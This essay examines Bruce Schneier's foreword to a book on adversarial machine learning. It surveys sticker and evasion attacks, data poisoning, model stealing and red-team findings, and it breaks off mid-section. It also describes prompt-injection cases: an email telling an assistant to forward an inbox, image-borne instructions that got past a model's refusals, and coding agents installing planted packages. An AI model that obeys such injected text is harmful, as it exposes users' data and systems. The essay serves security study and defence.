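# Bruce Schneier's foreword to "Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker"

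## The book, its authors and the attacks it describes

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Hyrum Anderson, is a general-audience book about adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately attack machine learning (ML) systems and how to defend them. An ML system is software that learns a task from example data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Wiley published the 224-page book in May 2023, with a foreword by the security technologist Bruce Schneier on machines that make decisions at scale. The publisher says it is based on hundreds of interviews with researchers, officials and executives, and the authors are giving the proceeds to two charities.

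Both authors had first-hand experience of attacks on AI systems and earned their living from AI security. Siva Kumar, whose job title at Microsoft was "Data Cowboy", founded the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their failures before outsiders do. Anderson used to lead that team. According to the biographies on Robust Intelligence's page for *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, he was a Distinguished Engineer at that company, which sells protection for AI systems, when the book was published.

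Schneier became known for his work in cryptography, particularly the textbook *Applied Cryptography* (1994) and the cipher Twofish. He later wrote about the politics and economics of security in books such as *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). According to SEAK Experts' *Bruce Schneier CV*, he lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School and is a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, where Siva Kumar is an affiliate.

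### The stop sign

The title adapts the last line of T. S. Eliot's "The Hollow Men", "Not with a bang but a whimper". A bug is a mistake in a program's code, and the sticker refers to an experiment that didn't need one. In the book's opening chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, the researcher Ivan Evtimov stands in a Seattle park holding a stop sign with two odd stickers on it and waits for a car to drive past.

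Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published the results in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). They wanted to make an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. Most earlier examples changed the pixels of a digital image, sometimes too faintly for a camera to register. An attack on the road is harder because distance and angle constantly change, the attacker cannot alter the background, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately.

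Given a classifier *f* and an image *x* with true label *y*, an adversarial example is an image *x′*, close to *x*, for which *f*(*x′*) is not *y*. In the targeted version, *f*(*x′*) must be a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker, here Speed Limit 45. The team's algorithm searches for an alteration that keeps three quantities low at once: its size, a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and the classifier's average distance from the target label over many photographs of the sign. The average matters most, because a pattern that succeeds from only one viewpoint scores badly. A mask confines the alteration to patches that look like graffiti, placed where the classifier is weakest.

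The main target was LISA-CNN, a small network that the researchers built and trained on 17 common American signs. LISA-CNN classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as Speed Limit 45 in all 15 laboratory positions, from 5 to 40 feet away. Its confidence ranged from 37% to 79%, and at some of the closest positions "stop" was a close second. For the road test, the team mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. The researchers also built a second classifier, trained on German signs with American stop signs swapped in, and the attack on it succeeded 80% of the time in the laboratory and 87.5% from the car. Stickers spelling out LOVE and HATE succeeded against LISA-CNN in only two thirds of the laboratory positions.

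Neither classifier was a car maker's system. The team knew every weight in the networks and cropped the sign out of each image by hand; when they used partly random crops instead, the targeted success rates fell to about 70% and 60%. A real car must also find the sign in the scene before classifying it, using a different kind of model, a detector. Lu and colleagues (2017) tried such signs on standard detectors and reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that an improved version of the method had since fooled one. Their original experiment shows that messy street conditions don't reliably protect a model, but leaves open whether stickers would make a commercial car drive through a junction.

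The book is uneven on this point. At the start of the second chapter Siva Kumar and Anderson concede that the simple story has a catch, since the stickers were "specially designed and precisely placed". Yet the next chapter, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, opens by describing an attack that fooled AI systems in autonomous vehicles, which is more than the paper demonstrated. (London's Science Museum now has the sign in its permanent collection.)

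### Other ways to attack a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker uses an adversarial example, changing the model's input but not the model itself. The most famous case, which the third chapter also describes, is a pair of photographs from the researcher Ian Goodfellow. People see the same panda in both, but an image classifier labels the altered one a gibbon. Spammers and phishers do something similar when they reword an email until it gets past the filter.

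Data poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later behaves wrongly. The standard example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016. The book's chapter on poisoning, *Here's Something I Found on the Web*, begins with a case in which data were badly skewed by accident. In July 2021 a teenager named Sarah Frank recommended a paid-survey site, Prolific, in a TikTok video that went viral, and two weeks later a Cornell doctoral student found that 91% of the respondents to his survey were female. Siva Kumar described a deliberate attack in October 2023 on Microsoft executive Ann Johnson's podcast, *Afternoon Cyber Tea*. An attacker plants material on web pages, Common Crawl collects those pages into its vast copy of the web, and model builders train on that copy. He put the cost at 60 dollars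 but did not say how much of the dataset that sum would corrupt.

Model stealing means copying a model, either by querying it many times or by taking its files. For example, a retailer's competitor could send the retailer's pricing system thousands of questions, record the answers and train an imitation on the pairs. The copy is valuable in itself and also makes evasion easier. Eykholt and colleagues justified their full access to the classifier partly by arguing that an attacker could closely approximate a car's model in this way.

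In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a model's answers to infer information about the people whose records it was trained on. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), a paper that Siva Kumar and Schneier wrote with two colleagues, gives the recovery of patients' genetic markers as an example. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set.

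Prompt injection became prominent just as the book came out. In this attack, someone places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. For example, an email might contain a line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Anderson said on the podcast that he and Siva Kumar had written the book before ChatGPT became popular, and that by October 2023 people asked most about prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its own restrictions).

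In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) asked 28 organisations which of these attacks would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing, four model inversion and two digital adversarial examples. None chose physical adversarial examples, the kind that gave the book its title. The researchers suggest this is because few of the organisations had anything like a car or a drone to protect. That seems right, and it makes the sticker more useful as a symbol of the field than as a guide to the attacks most businesses have to fear.

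### The argument of the book

The book's argument, at its strongest, is that people already let AI systems take part in decisions that can ruin or end a life, and trust those systems more than the record justifies. On this account, an adversary with modest skill can sometimes make the systems fail, defences keep breaking, and the companies best placed to fix this earn more by shipping the next feature.

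In the introduction to *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, Siva Kumar and Anderson (2023) discuss trust using a scene from the film *Legally Blonde*. A law professor asks a student whether he would stake his life on an answer he has just given confidently, and he loses his confidence. They write that AI systems answer with "little self-doubt" while driving cars and recommending diagnoses. Anderson said on the podcast that people trust these systems because they watch one do a job well and then credit it with abilities that nobody trained into it. According to the blogger Curtis McHale's reading notes, *Not with a Bug but with a Sticker*, the first chapter reports that reviewers examined 415 AI tools for diagnosing COVID and found none fit for clinical use. This is good evidence of misplaced trust, but the argument also needs evidence about hacking, which the figure doesn't provide.

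The claim about skill rests partly on the example of Nicolas Papernot, now a professor in Toronto. Siva Kumar says Papernot began as a graduate student who knew no machine learning, learned it from YouTube videos and went on to break some of the best models of the day without access to their internals. If such attacks work in general, keeping a model secret protects it very little. This matters because the stop-sign team did have full access, and left open whether its method would work without it.

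Siva Kumar and Anderson write that if ML experts agree on anything, it is that detecting and defending against adversarial examples is hard. They are replying to Elon Musk, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2019 that protecting Tesla's cars from such inputs was very easy, because the system need only recognise an input that looks like an attack and exclude it. According to McHale's notes, the book later reports that researchers have broken each new defence given a little time, and that hostile queries look much like ordinary ones, which would defeat Musk's proposal. McHale writes "impossible" where the chapter's opening has only "hard", but "hard" is enough for the argument.

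The sixth chapter is about economics and has headings in pirate English. Its argument, according to McHale, is that Windows has bugs because Microsoft is racing Apple to add features, not because its programmers are ignorant of security, and that AI companies are in the same position. This is an old idea in the security world (Schneier co-wrote an article called "Economics of Information Security" in 2005). The 2020 survey gives it some support. All 28 organisations called AI security important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their ML systems. The sample leaned heavily towards security firms, hospitals, banks and government bodies, which one would expect to be ahead of other organisations.

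The same survey also supports a rival explanation, that companies don't know enough about the threat. Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial ML, and many security analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits had protection built in. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 21 practitioners about why their projects lacked defences, remark that most earlier accounts blame missing knowledge. Training and books like this one can cure ignorance, but if the problem is incentives, a well-informed company will still leave its models exposed until a law, a customer or a disaster gives it enough reason to protect them.

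The last chapter, *The Big One*, seems to expect the disaster. It opens with seven members of the L0pht hacker group before a US Senate committee, whose chairman asks whether they could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. One of its headings, "This Looks Futuristic", echoes what a security analyst in the survey said about attacks on ML while worrying about phishing and malware. Still, neither author wants companies to delay adopting AI. Anderson compared AI in 2023 to the internet in 1999, when teenagers were knocking major websites offline, and advised companies to adopt it anyway and start with ordinary security hygiene.

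### Schneier's earlier papers with Siva Kumar

Schneier was an unsurprising choice for the foreword because he and Siva Kumar had written two papers together in 2020. Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School and Jonathon Penney of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab co-wrote both.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* examines whether researchers who looked for these weaknesses in commercial systems from Tesla, Google, Microsoft and others could be breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American federal law against hacking. Its four authors concluded that the answer depended on where the researcher was, because courts disagreed about what counts as unauthorised access. Stealing or poisoning a model might be an offence in one part of the country and lawful in another, and a careful researcher might avoid the work altogether. They predicted that the Supreme Court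 would read the law narrowly in a pending case, *Van Buren v. United States*, and argued that this would benefit security. The Court did read it narrowly, in June 2021. In May 2022 the Justice Department went further and told its lawyers to decline to prosecute good-faith security research. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report that Siva Kumar co-wrote, quotes this policy in its notes on the hacking law. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

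The other paper fits the book less well. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) begin by observing that most ML systems exist for "making decisions at scale", usually without a human involved, and that the people affected seldom have a say. Some of those people have good reasons to attack. A facial recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Membership inference could show someone that a company had put her photograph in its database, which might help her sue. Adversarial examples could hide the faces of demonstrators in published pictures, and extracting a lender's model might be the only way to discover that it was using race.

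Every defence also blocks these uses. The authors imagine an arms race between protesters and a surveillance state. The protesters wear masks, and the state adopts software that recognises people despite them. They switch to adversarial clothing, and the state uses a toolkit to harden its models. Finally they turn to specially printed glasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or gait. Security engineers would have helped the state at each step while doing what their profession regards as good work.

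Albert and colleagues borrow their remedy from campaigns against commercial spyware. They say vendors should follow the UN's principles on business and human rights, turn away abusive governments and refuse to harden systems against protesters. They admit that such voluntary rules have done poorly against spyware. Their suggestion that ML products log and report attacks also looks risky, because the log would give the kind of state they describe a list of dissidents.

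## What the foreword argues about decisions at scale

Schneier's foreword returns to decisions at scale, a theme of his 2020 paper on politics. It is at most four pages long, judging by the table of contents in Siva Kumar and Anderson's book.

Schneier opens his foreword to Siva Kumar and Anderson's book by defining AI as "a decision-making tool" that can replace human decision-makers. He says that replacing them also changes the "speed, scale, scope, and sophistication" of the decisions. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist who later wrote a book with Schneier, explained the four words in a Big Think interview, *AI Is a Power Amplifier*. Speed means making decisions faster, scale means performing more tasks at the same time, and scope means performing more types of task. Sophistication means weighing more factors at once than a person can, since people can hold perhaps five to seven ideas in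 mind.

Schneier calls speed and sophistication easy. Computers are much faster than people, and he expects them to make better decisions "if not now, eventually", because they can keep more variables in working memory. He is right about speed, but sophistication is harder than he allows. The stop-sign classifier had the whole sign in view and still labelled it a speed limit, which no driver would do. A machine can take in a lot of information and still decide badly if it has learned to rely on the wrong parts.

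Schneier then turns to scale, with medical diagnosis, content moderation, individual education and turn-by-turn driving as his examples. He says the world has too few medical technicians, moderators, private tutors and chauffeurs to meet the demand. Where nobody is available, a machine only has to be better than no decision at all, whereas the usual case for automation is that the machine is cheaper or better than the person it replaces. The argument works well for tutoring but badly for driving, because most people without a chauffeur drive themselves, so the machine replaces a human who was already making the decisions.

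The free preview of the foreword stops mid-sentence soon afterwards, at "this is the problem that ML promises". Up to that point, Schneier doesn't mention an attacker or call AI a new attack surface (all the points where an attacker can try to affect a system).

### The Facebook calculation

Schneier writes that Facebook receives "something like 600,000 updates every second". He calculates that if a moderator needed five seconds for each and worked a reasonable week, the company would have to hire at least 160,000 people, "which is never going to happen".

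The figures are inconsistent. If Facebook receives 600,000 updates a second and each takes five seconds to review, 3 million people must be reviewing at all times. Covering one position for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 employees working about 40 hours each, so Facebook would need 12.6 million moderators.

The printed rate is probably a slip for 600,000 a minute, which would keep 50,000 people busy at once. Covering 24 hours in shifts of seven and a half hours takes 3.2 people for each place, which gives exactly 160,000. That assumes nobody has a day off, and on 40-hour weeks the answer is 210,000. The traffic figures don't clearly support either rate. Vice reported that Facebook's two billion users made billions of posts a day. The printed rate comes to 52 billion a day, or 26 from every user, which is hard to believe. But 600,000 a minute comes to only 864 million a day, which is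 too few. Two billion a day, the least that "billions" can mean, would take about 486,000 moderators on 40-hour weeks.

The larger numbers strengthen Schneier's argument. Even a company as rich as Facebook could not plausibly hire 12.6 million people, which is more than the population of Belgium. A sceptic could argue that it might hire 160,000 if a law forced it to, since that is only about eleven times the 15,000 content reviewers reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook's CTO Is at War With Bad Content*.

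In practice, according to IEEE Spectrum, Facebook's automated systems scanned every piece of content in the fraction of a second before it appeared, blocked clear violations and sent other cases to human moderators. ML therefore decided much of what the moderators saw. Vice reported that they reviewed more than 10 million potentially rule-breaking posts a week, and calculated that they would make tens of thousands of mistakes a day even if they met the company's target of less than 1% error. Someone who wanted to publish forbidden material had to get it past the software first, and users could still report it after that.

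### One trick, many copies

Scale matters for security because copies of a model make the same mistakes, unlike people, who err independently. This is an inference, since Schneier doesn't make the point in the part of the foreword that is free to read.

If a platform employs 1,000 moderators who judge independently, and each trick has a 1% chance of fooling each moderator, a trick fools about ten of them on average. If the platform replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model that is fooled by 1% of tricks, the average stays the same, but each trick fools either every copy or none.

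That favours an attacker who can experiment. If she privately tries 300 unrelated tricks on one copy, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one works, and any trick that works on that copy works on all the others. Trying 300 tricks on a single moderator would probably turn up one that fools him and about ten of his colleagues.

Real cases are less clear-cut than these invented figures. Moderators follow a common rulebook, and some confidence tricks have worked on people for centuries, so human errors aren't fully independent. Companies also use different models, and an attacker may have no copy to practise on, although Papernot broke models without access to their internals. Scale helps the defender too, because a company can correct every copy overnight and can't retrain 15,000 people nearly as fast. But that advantage shrinks if researchers really have broken each new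 defence against adversarial examples, as the book reports, because a correction would then last only until someone found the next trick.

### How three dimensions became four

Schneier had used most of these terms for years, at first when discussing weapons. "The issue is going to be speed, scale, scope," he told a Boston conference in December 2017, according to AIwire's *Fending off AI Armageddon*. He wanted to know whether it would take a second, an hour or a day to switch off an autonomous weapon that was doing the wrong thing, or whether no one could.

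He also doubted the usual safeguard, a "human in the loop" who approves what the machine proposes. Schneier argued that an officer who knows he won't override the targeting system doesn't really count as one. Neither does a doctor who signs off on a machine's cancer diagnosis, knowing that the machine is right more often than she is. The foreword also uses medicine as an example, but there ML can meet the demand because people are taken out of the loop. The two positions are compatible, but together they imply that a hospital will struggle to have both diagnosis at scale and a doctor who properly checks each result.

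Schneier added sophistication to the list later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2018) gave computers the advantage in speed, scale and scope, because they can launch attacks in milliseconds and infect millions of machines. He gave humans the advantage in thinking and reasoning. He still named only those first three qualities in April 2021, when he introduced his report *The Coming AI Hackers*. By hacking he meant exploiting the loopholes in any system of rules, including tax codes and markets. Schneier (2021) wrote in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* that AI would do this at "unprecedented speed, scale, and scope". He called the change "a difference in kind" in a passage of the report that appears in Route Fifty's *When artificial intelligence learns to attack us* (2021).

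Some of the foreword's wording also comes from this work. *When AI Becomes the Hacker* quotes an earlier essay in which Schneier writes "Computers are much faster than people" and then asks what an AI might do if it were given the entire US tax code and told to minimise the tax owed. All four dimensions appear in *Prepare for AI Hackers*, a Harvard Magazine article about his book *A Hacker's Mind*, which was published a few months before the foreword.

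In 2018 Schneier left reasoning to people, but in the foreword he expected computers to overtake them eventually. In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents "now rival and sometimes surpass even elite human hackers in sophistication". But hacking suits AI agents because they can tell at once whether a break-in worked. At the Boston conference Schneier had tied ML's usefulness in security to tasks with a good feedback loop. Many of the decisions in the foreword have a poor one, such as tutoring, where it may take years to learn whether a lesson did any good.

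### *Rewiring Democracy* and its reviewer

Schneier used the four dimensions again in a June 2025 essay on jobs and then in *Rewiring Democracy*, a book about government that he and Sanders published with MIT Press that October. In government, scale brings a further danger because machines follow orders. Sanders told Jacobsen (2025) that AI "takes the command of one person" and carries it out with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than any human could.

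A new policy takes time to pass down through layers of officials. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Sanders says he thinks this delay has sheltered American democracy from authoritarian impulses in the executive. A country might lose that protection if it automated the officials' decisions, because whoever is at the top would have "a central button or lever".

Schneier and Seva Gunitsky's article for *Foreign Affairs*, listed in Schneier's *Essays* (2026), begins with a protest on Russian television. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Channel One, burst onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Gunitsky and Schneier write that nobody has protested on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and fear. They also cite Margarita Simonyan of the RT network, who said in 2024 that a growing number of its anchors are not real people. A generated anchor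 will never hold up a sign in protest, but an intruder who took control of the system could also make it say what they wanted.

*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a December 2025 review of the book available on Schneier's website, says that Schneier and Sanders lay out the benefits of AI "uncritically" and list products without evaluating how well they perform. The reviewer writes that AI can clearly do more, and faster, "but to what end if the results are not better?"

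The question also applies to the foreword, where Schneier largely assumes that decisions will be better and moves on to scale. Sanders partly answers it in the Big Think interview. He says tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, so a system that decided no better than today's officials, but sooner, would still do good. He adds that the same system could spread a bias through every claim, which is why the missing evaluations matter.

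The reviewer is less fair about the book's tone. By the reviewer's own account, Schneier and Sanders follow each benefit with a matching harm, and they also apply the four dimensions to "bias, discrimination, and exploitation". The reviewer also objects to their demand that AI be "reasonably secure", preferring just "secure". Schneier has the stronger position here, because no security engineer can honestly promise complete security.

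### AI in the US government

On 14 April 2026 the White House budget office disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the federal government. The list was 70% longer than the Biden administration's last one, which implies about 2,100 uses then. In their *Guardian* essay *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) describe this use of AI as "a transfer of decision processes from human to machine on a massive scale".

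The health department has hired the data company Palantir to scan grant applications and flag those that don't align with the administration's ideology. The Bureau of Prisons is developing a system to predict misconduct by new inmates. The Department of Veterans Affairs is developing one that would monitor calls to its crisis line and assess each caller's risk of suicide. The Department of Energy is testing AI that could respond to safety incidents in nuclear reactors without waiting for an operator.

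Sanders and Schneier note that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades, often with biased and ineffective results. They add that automatic control of reactors is well studied and that the Biden administration began the AI project. They think any of these programmes could be run responsibly, but most entries on the list are about a sentence long, so a reader can't tell whether a given programme will be.

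The total is weaker evidence of scale than it looks. In Sanders's terms, a longer list of uses shows growing scope, not how many decisions each system makes. Some of the uses are only plans. Another 70 are for translation, up from 58 in 2024, and a translation tool need not decide anything about the person speaking. But translation fits the foreword's argument from shortage. Sanders and Schneier defend the border agency's tool, arguing that an officer with a competent AI translator is better than one who can't communicate at all.

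For systems that do decide, they admire a 2016 French law. It requires the government to tell people when an algorithm has helped decide their case, opens the algorithm to public records requests and lets people appeal to a human. Appeals bring back some of the shortage that the algorithm was meant to relieve, and they work only if the human reviewer is willing to overrule the algorithm. In 2017, Schneier doubted that reviewers would be.

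Sanders and Schneier do not discuss attackers, but the grant scanner could face an evasion attack, and many people would sympathize with the attacker. An applicant who worked out which phrases the scanner flags could tell every other applicant in the country, and thousands of proposals might then pass with the same substance in different words.

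## Whether attackers will target the model or the software around it

In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), a short essay for the magazine *IEEE Computer*, Schneier predicted that most attackers would target the software around a model rather than the model itself. An applicant who rewords a grant proposal to get past a scanner is attacking the model. Someone who breaks into the scanner's server and marks the proposal as approved is attacking the software around it, and doesn't need to know that the scanner uses a model.

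### Schneier's case for the software

Schneier's main example starts from the stop-sign experiment and a similar one with a 3D-printed turtle, which an ML system classified as a gun from any angle. He asks what would happen if somebody hacked into the system and swapped the labels "gun" and "turtle", or "stop" and "45 mi/h". The software would not detect the swap, because it only matches images with names that people have given it. He considers this "far easier" than the mathematical attack, and it would still work on a model that no sticker could fool.

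Whether swapping labels is easier than using a sticker depends on what the attacker can reach. Anyone can put a sticker on a public sign, but swapping labels means changing files on the car or at its manufacturer. A swap is also easier to notice, because the car would misread every stop sign. But one break-in at the manufacturer could affect every car it has sold.

The more general argument is that a model and its training data are files on a networked computer. A thief who could copy a model by sending it thousands of questions could more easily break in and take the file. Someone who wants the training data is better off exploiting an unpatched server than inferring the data from the model's answers.

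Schneier had seen this happen in cryptography. Academics have broken many ciphers, but attackers mostly go around the encryption, through the operating system, the network or the user. A cipher that academics call broken may still be safe to use, because "broken" means only that some attack is quicker than trying every key, and that attack can take far more work than hacking the computer.

Schneier still thinks the mathematics of encryption matters. An eavesdropper who can break a cipher can record everyone's traffic and decrypt it later without hacking anyone's computer. Hacking takes time and expertise for each target, so even the US National Security Agency (NSA) has to choose whom to hack. Strong encryption protects ordinary people by forcing the agency to make that choice.

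Attacks on ML fall somewhere between eavesdropping and breaking into a network. Feeding a model misleading inputs is less passive than eavesdropping, but it uses the model much as its owner intended, so it is safer for the attacker than a break-in and probably easier to repeat. Schneier also expects far more kinds of ML system than ciphers, which limits how many systems any one attack will work on.

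Schneier admits that the analogy with cryptography "only goes so far", because ML is a "sloppy misunderstood mess" without cryptography's mathematical foundations. He still expects ML security to develop in the same way. Cryptographers in the 1990s also found attacks easy and defences short-lived, and then the science settled down. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their working ML systems in the three years before the essay. Schneier expects such attacks to stop being the norm as ML security improves, leaving the surrounding software as the weakest link.

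This is the weakest part of the essay. If cryptography matured because it had sound mathematics to build on, its history is a poor guide to machine learning security, which has no such foundation.

### The book's larger claim

Wiley promotes Siva Kumar and Anderson's book as an account of the most significant risk to AI systems already in use. That claim is about how dangerous attackers are compared with other problems, such as bias or honest error. Schneier's essay is about how attackers get in, so he and Wiley could both be right.

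The book's evidence shows that models are easy to fool and that few organisations defend them, but it doesn't establish that attacks should rank first. That would require comparing the harm from attacks with the harm from ordinary mistakes, and the 415 COVID tools the book describes were unfit for use even without an attack.

Schneier's essay and the book agree about most other things. Schneier wrote that defences for ML are "regularly broken soon after they're made public", and the book reports the same. Anderson's advice to start with ordinary security hygiene also fits the essay. They differ most clearly about the future, because the book ends by preparing readers for a disaster, while Schneier expected the science to improve.

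So Schneier could write the foreword without contradicting his essay. He wrote the essay in the same year as his two papers with Siva Kumar, and says in it that he is "starting to love adversarial ML" and wants the research to continue. He reposted it on his blog in February 2023, three months before the book came out, noting that he had forgotten to do so earlier. The foreword is about decisions at scale, which matter whichever way an attacker gets in, because a swapped label can mislead every copy of a model just as a good adversarial example can.

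### The sceptics' arithmetic

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) ask whether most companies should use robust models, which an adversary can't easily subvert. Training a robust model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the finished model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs because it ignores weak patterns that help with prediction but are easy to exploit.

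Their cost model compares the two options. Let *A* be the accuracy of the ordinary model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. The expected cost per prediction is then:

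- ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*
- robust model: [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*](1 − *A* + *z*)

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the options break even when the robust model's accuracy, *z*, equals *Ap*, the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs that aren't attacks. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, even before counting the extra cost of training.

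The result changes greatly if attacks cost more than ordinary mistakes. In Raff and colleagues' example of a loan, a borrower approved by mistake may still repay, voluntarily or under a court order, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the robust model in the example needs to be only 86% accurate to be worth having. At a hundred times the cost, 47% is enough. A bank could therefore use the formula to justify a robust model.

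To judge how likely attacks are, Raff and colleagues sort them by how much the attacker knows. They consider attacks that rely on complete knowledge of the model impractical, since anyone with that much access has easier options. For instance, an intruder in a hospital's network could change a patient's record instead of subtly altering a scan to fool the diagnostic model. Schneier uses the same reasoning in his label-swap example.

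They rate evasion as realistic for attackers who know less. They consider model inversion solvable through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that answers reveal little about any one person. They call poisoning unrealistic, although ten of the 28 organisations in the 2020 survey feared it most. They propose cryptographically signing each item of training data and its label, so that any later change is detectable. Signing would expose Schneier's label-swapper if he tampered with the training data. It wouldn't stop someone who planted text on a web page before anyone collected it, and they concede that an attacker might still corrupt the source.

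They then examine eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Robust ML seemed necessary in only two of them. In one, researchers worked out how to make malware look harmless to Cylance's antivirus product, which they could study because the company sold it to home users. In the other, a badly configured web service exposed a facial recognition company's code and training data, so the first failure was in ordinary security.

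Several of the other attacks look less worthwhile on inspection. Academics copied a translation model for one pair of languages, but commercial services cover over 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the work more than 5,000 times to copy every pair. A printed patch on a hat can defeat facial recognition, but any guard who sees it can tell that the wearer is hiding something.

The Chinese tax fraud case is harder to dismiss. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Raff and colleagues reply that fingerprints or in-person registration would have greatly reduced the risk. That is probably true, but the criminals still succeeded by fooling the model. A company's best defence against an attack on its model may be outside the model.

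The selection of cases also favours the sceptics, because it excludes attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Of all attacks on a model, these require the fewest resources.

Raff and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than their title suggests. They recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others, and say everyone else should plan for them in the long term. Otherwise, they warn, as companies secure their software, attacking the model "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". Schneier predicted the reverse, expecting models to improve until the software around them was the weakest link.

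### Which route attackers take

Microsoft's AI Red Team has attacked both models and the software around them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which Siva Kumar co-wrote, describes more than 80 operations up to October 2024. One of its examples fits Schneier's prediction. A product processed videos with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, and a malicious file could make the server contact internal systems that outsiders should not be able to reach. The flaw was of a well-known type, and the developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network.

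Other operations exploited the model. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the team typed a request, but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. In another operation, the team used prompt injection to discover a product's internal functions and produce a script that ran them, then extracted users' private data. That attack required both a model that followed an attacker's instructions and a system that let the model act on them.

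Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked at least as well as calculating the ideal change to an input. They cite a 2022 paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and others, who looked at 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded an ML phishing detector. The phishers had cropped images, masked parts of them and stretched company logos.

Schneier's 2020 essay contrasted complex mathematics with ordinary hacking. He was right that criminals would avoid the mathematics, but he left out attacks on the model that don't require any. A phisher can attack a model by stretching a logo, and anyone who can write a sentence can attempt prompt injection.

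Some researchers had noticed this at the time. Evtimov, who held the stop sign in the Seattle park, later joined a team that had full access to working ML systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues judged crude attacks more probable than adversarial examples and "just as hard to defend against". They often found the weakness in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed it.

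None of this shows how often real attackers target the model rather than the software around it. Microsoft's team picked its own methods and published five cases to illustrate its lessons, not as a representative sample.

In September 2026, Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* described an experiment closer to real conditions. Researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains of large companies and defence contractors for files written for AI systems to read. On 120 sites, those files pointed to code packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and put code there that would report back to them. Within an hour it reported from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. Coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, were involved in the installations.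 Planting bad packages is a conventional attack on software, but here it worked because the agents relied on the files.

Attacks made with AI are different from attacks on AI systems. Schneier (2026), in *AI Security*, divides the field into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and wants researchers to know which one they are working on. A November 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) belongs under security from AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks.

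That doesn't show how attackers get into AI systems in particular, but it does affect Schneier's reasoning. In 2020 he thought attacks on models could scale better than hacking, because hackers had to work on one target at a time. AI agents now search for weaknesses exhaustively and cheaply. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that attackers could exploit at scale the flaws that organisations used to tolerate. If hackers no longer have to choose their victims so carefully, attacking the model loses some of its advantage. For now, though, the agents are noisy and easy to detect.

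### Whether the defences are maturing

The NCSC is pessimistic about fixing language models. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database carries them out. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

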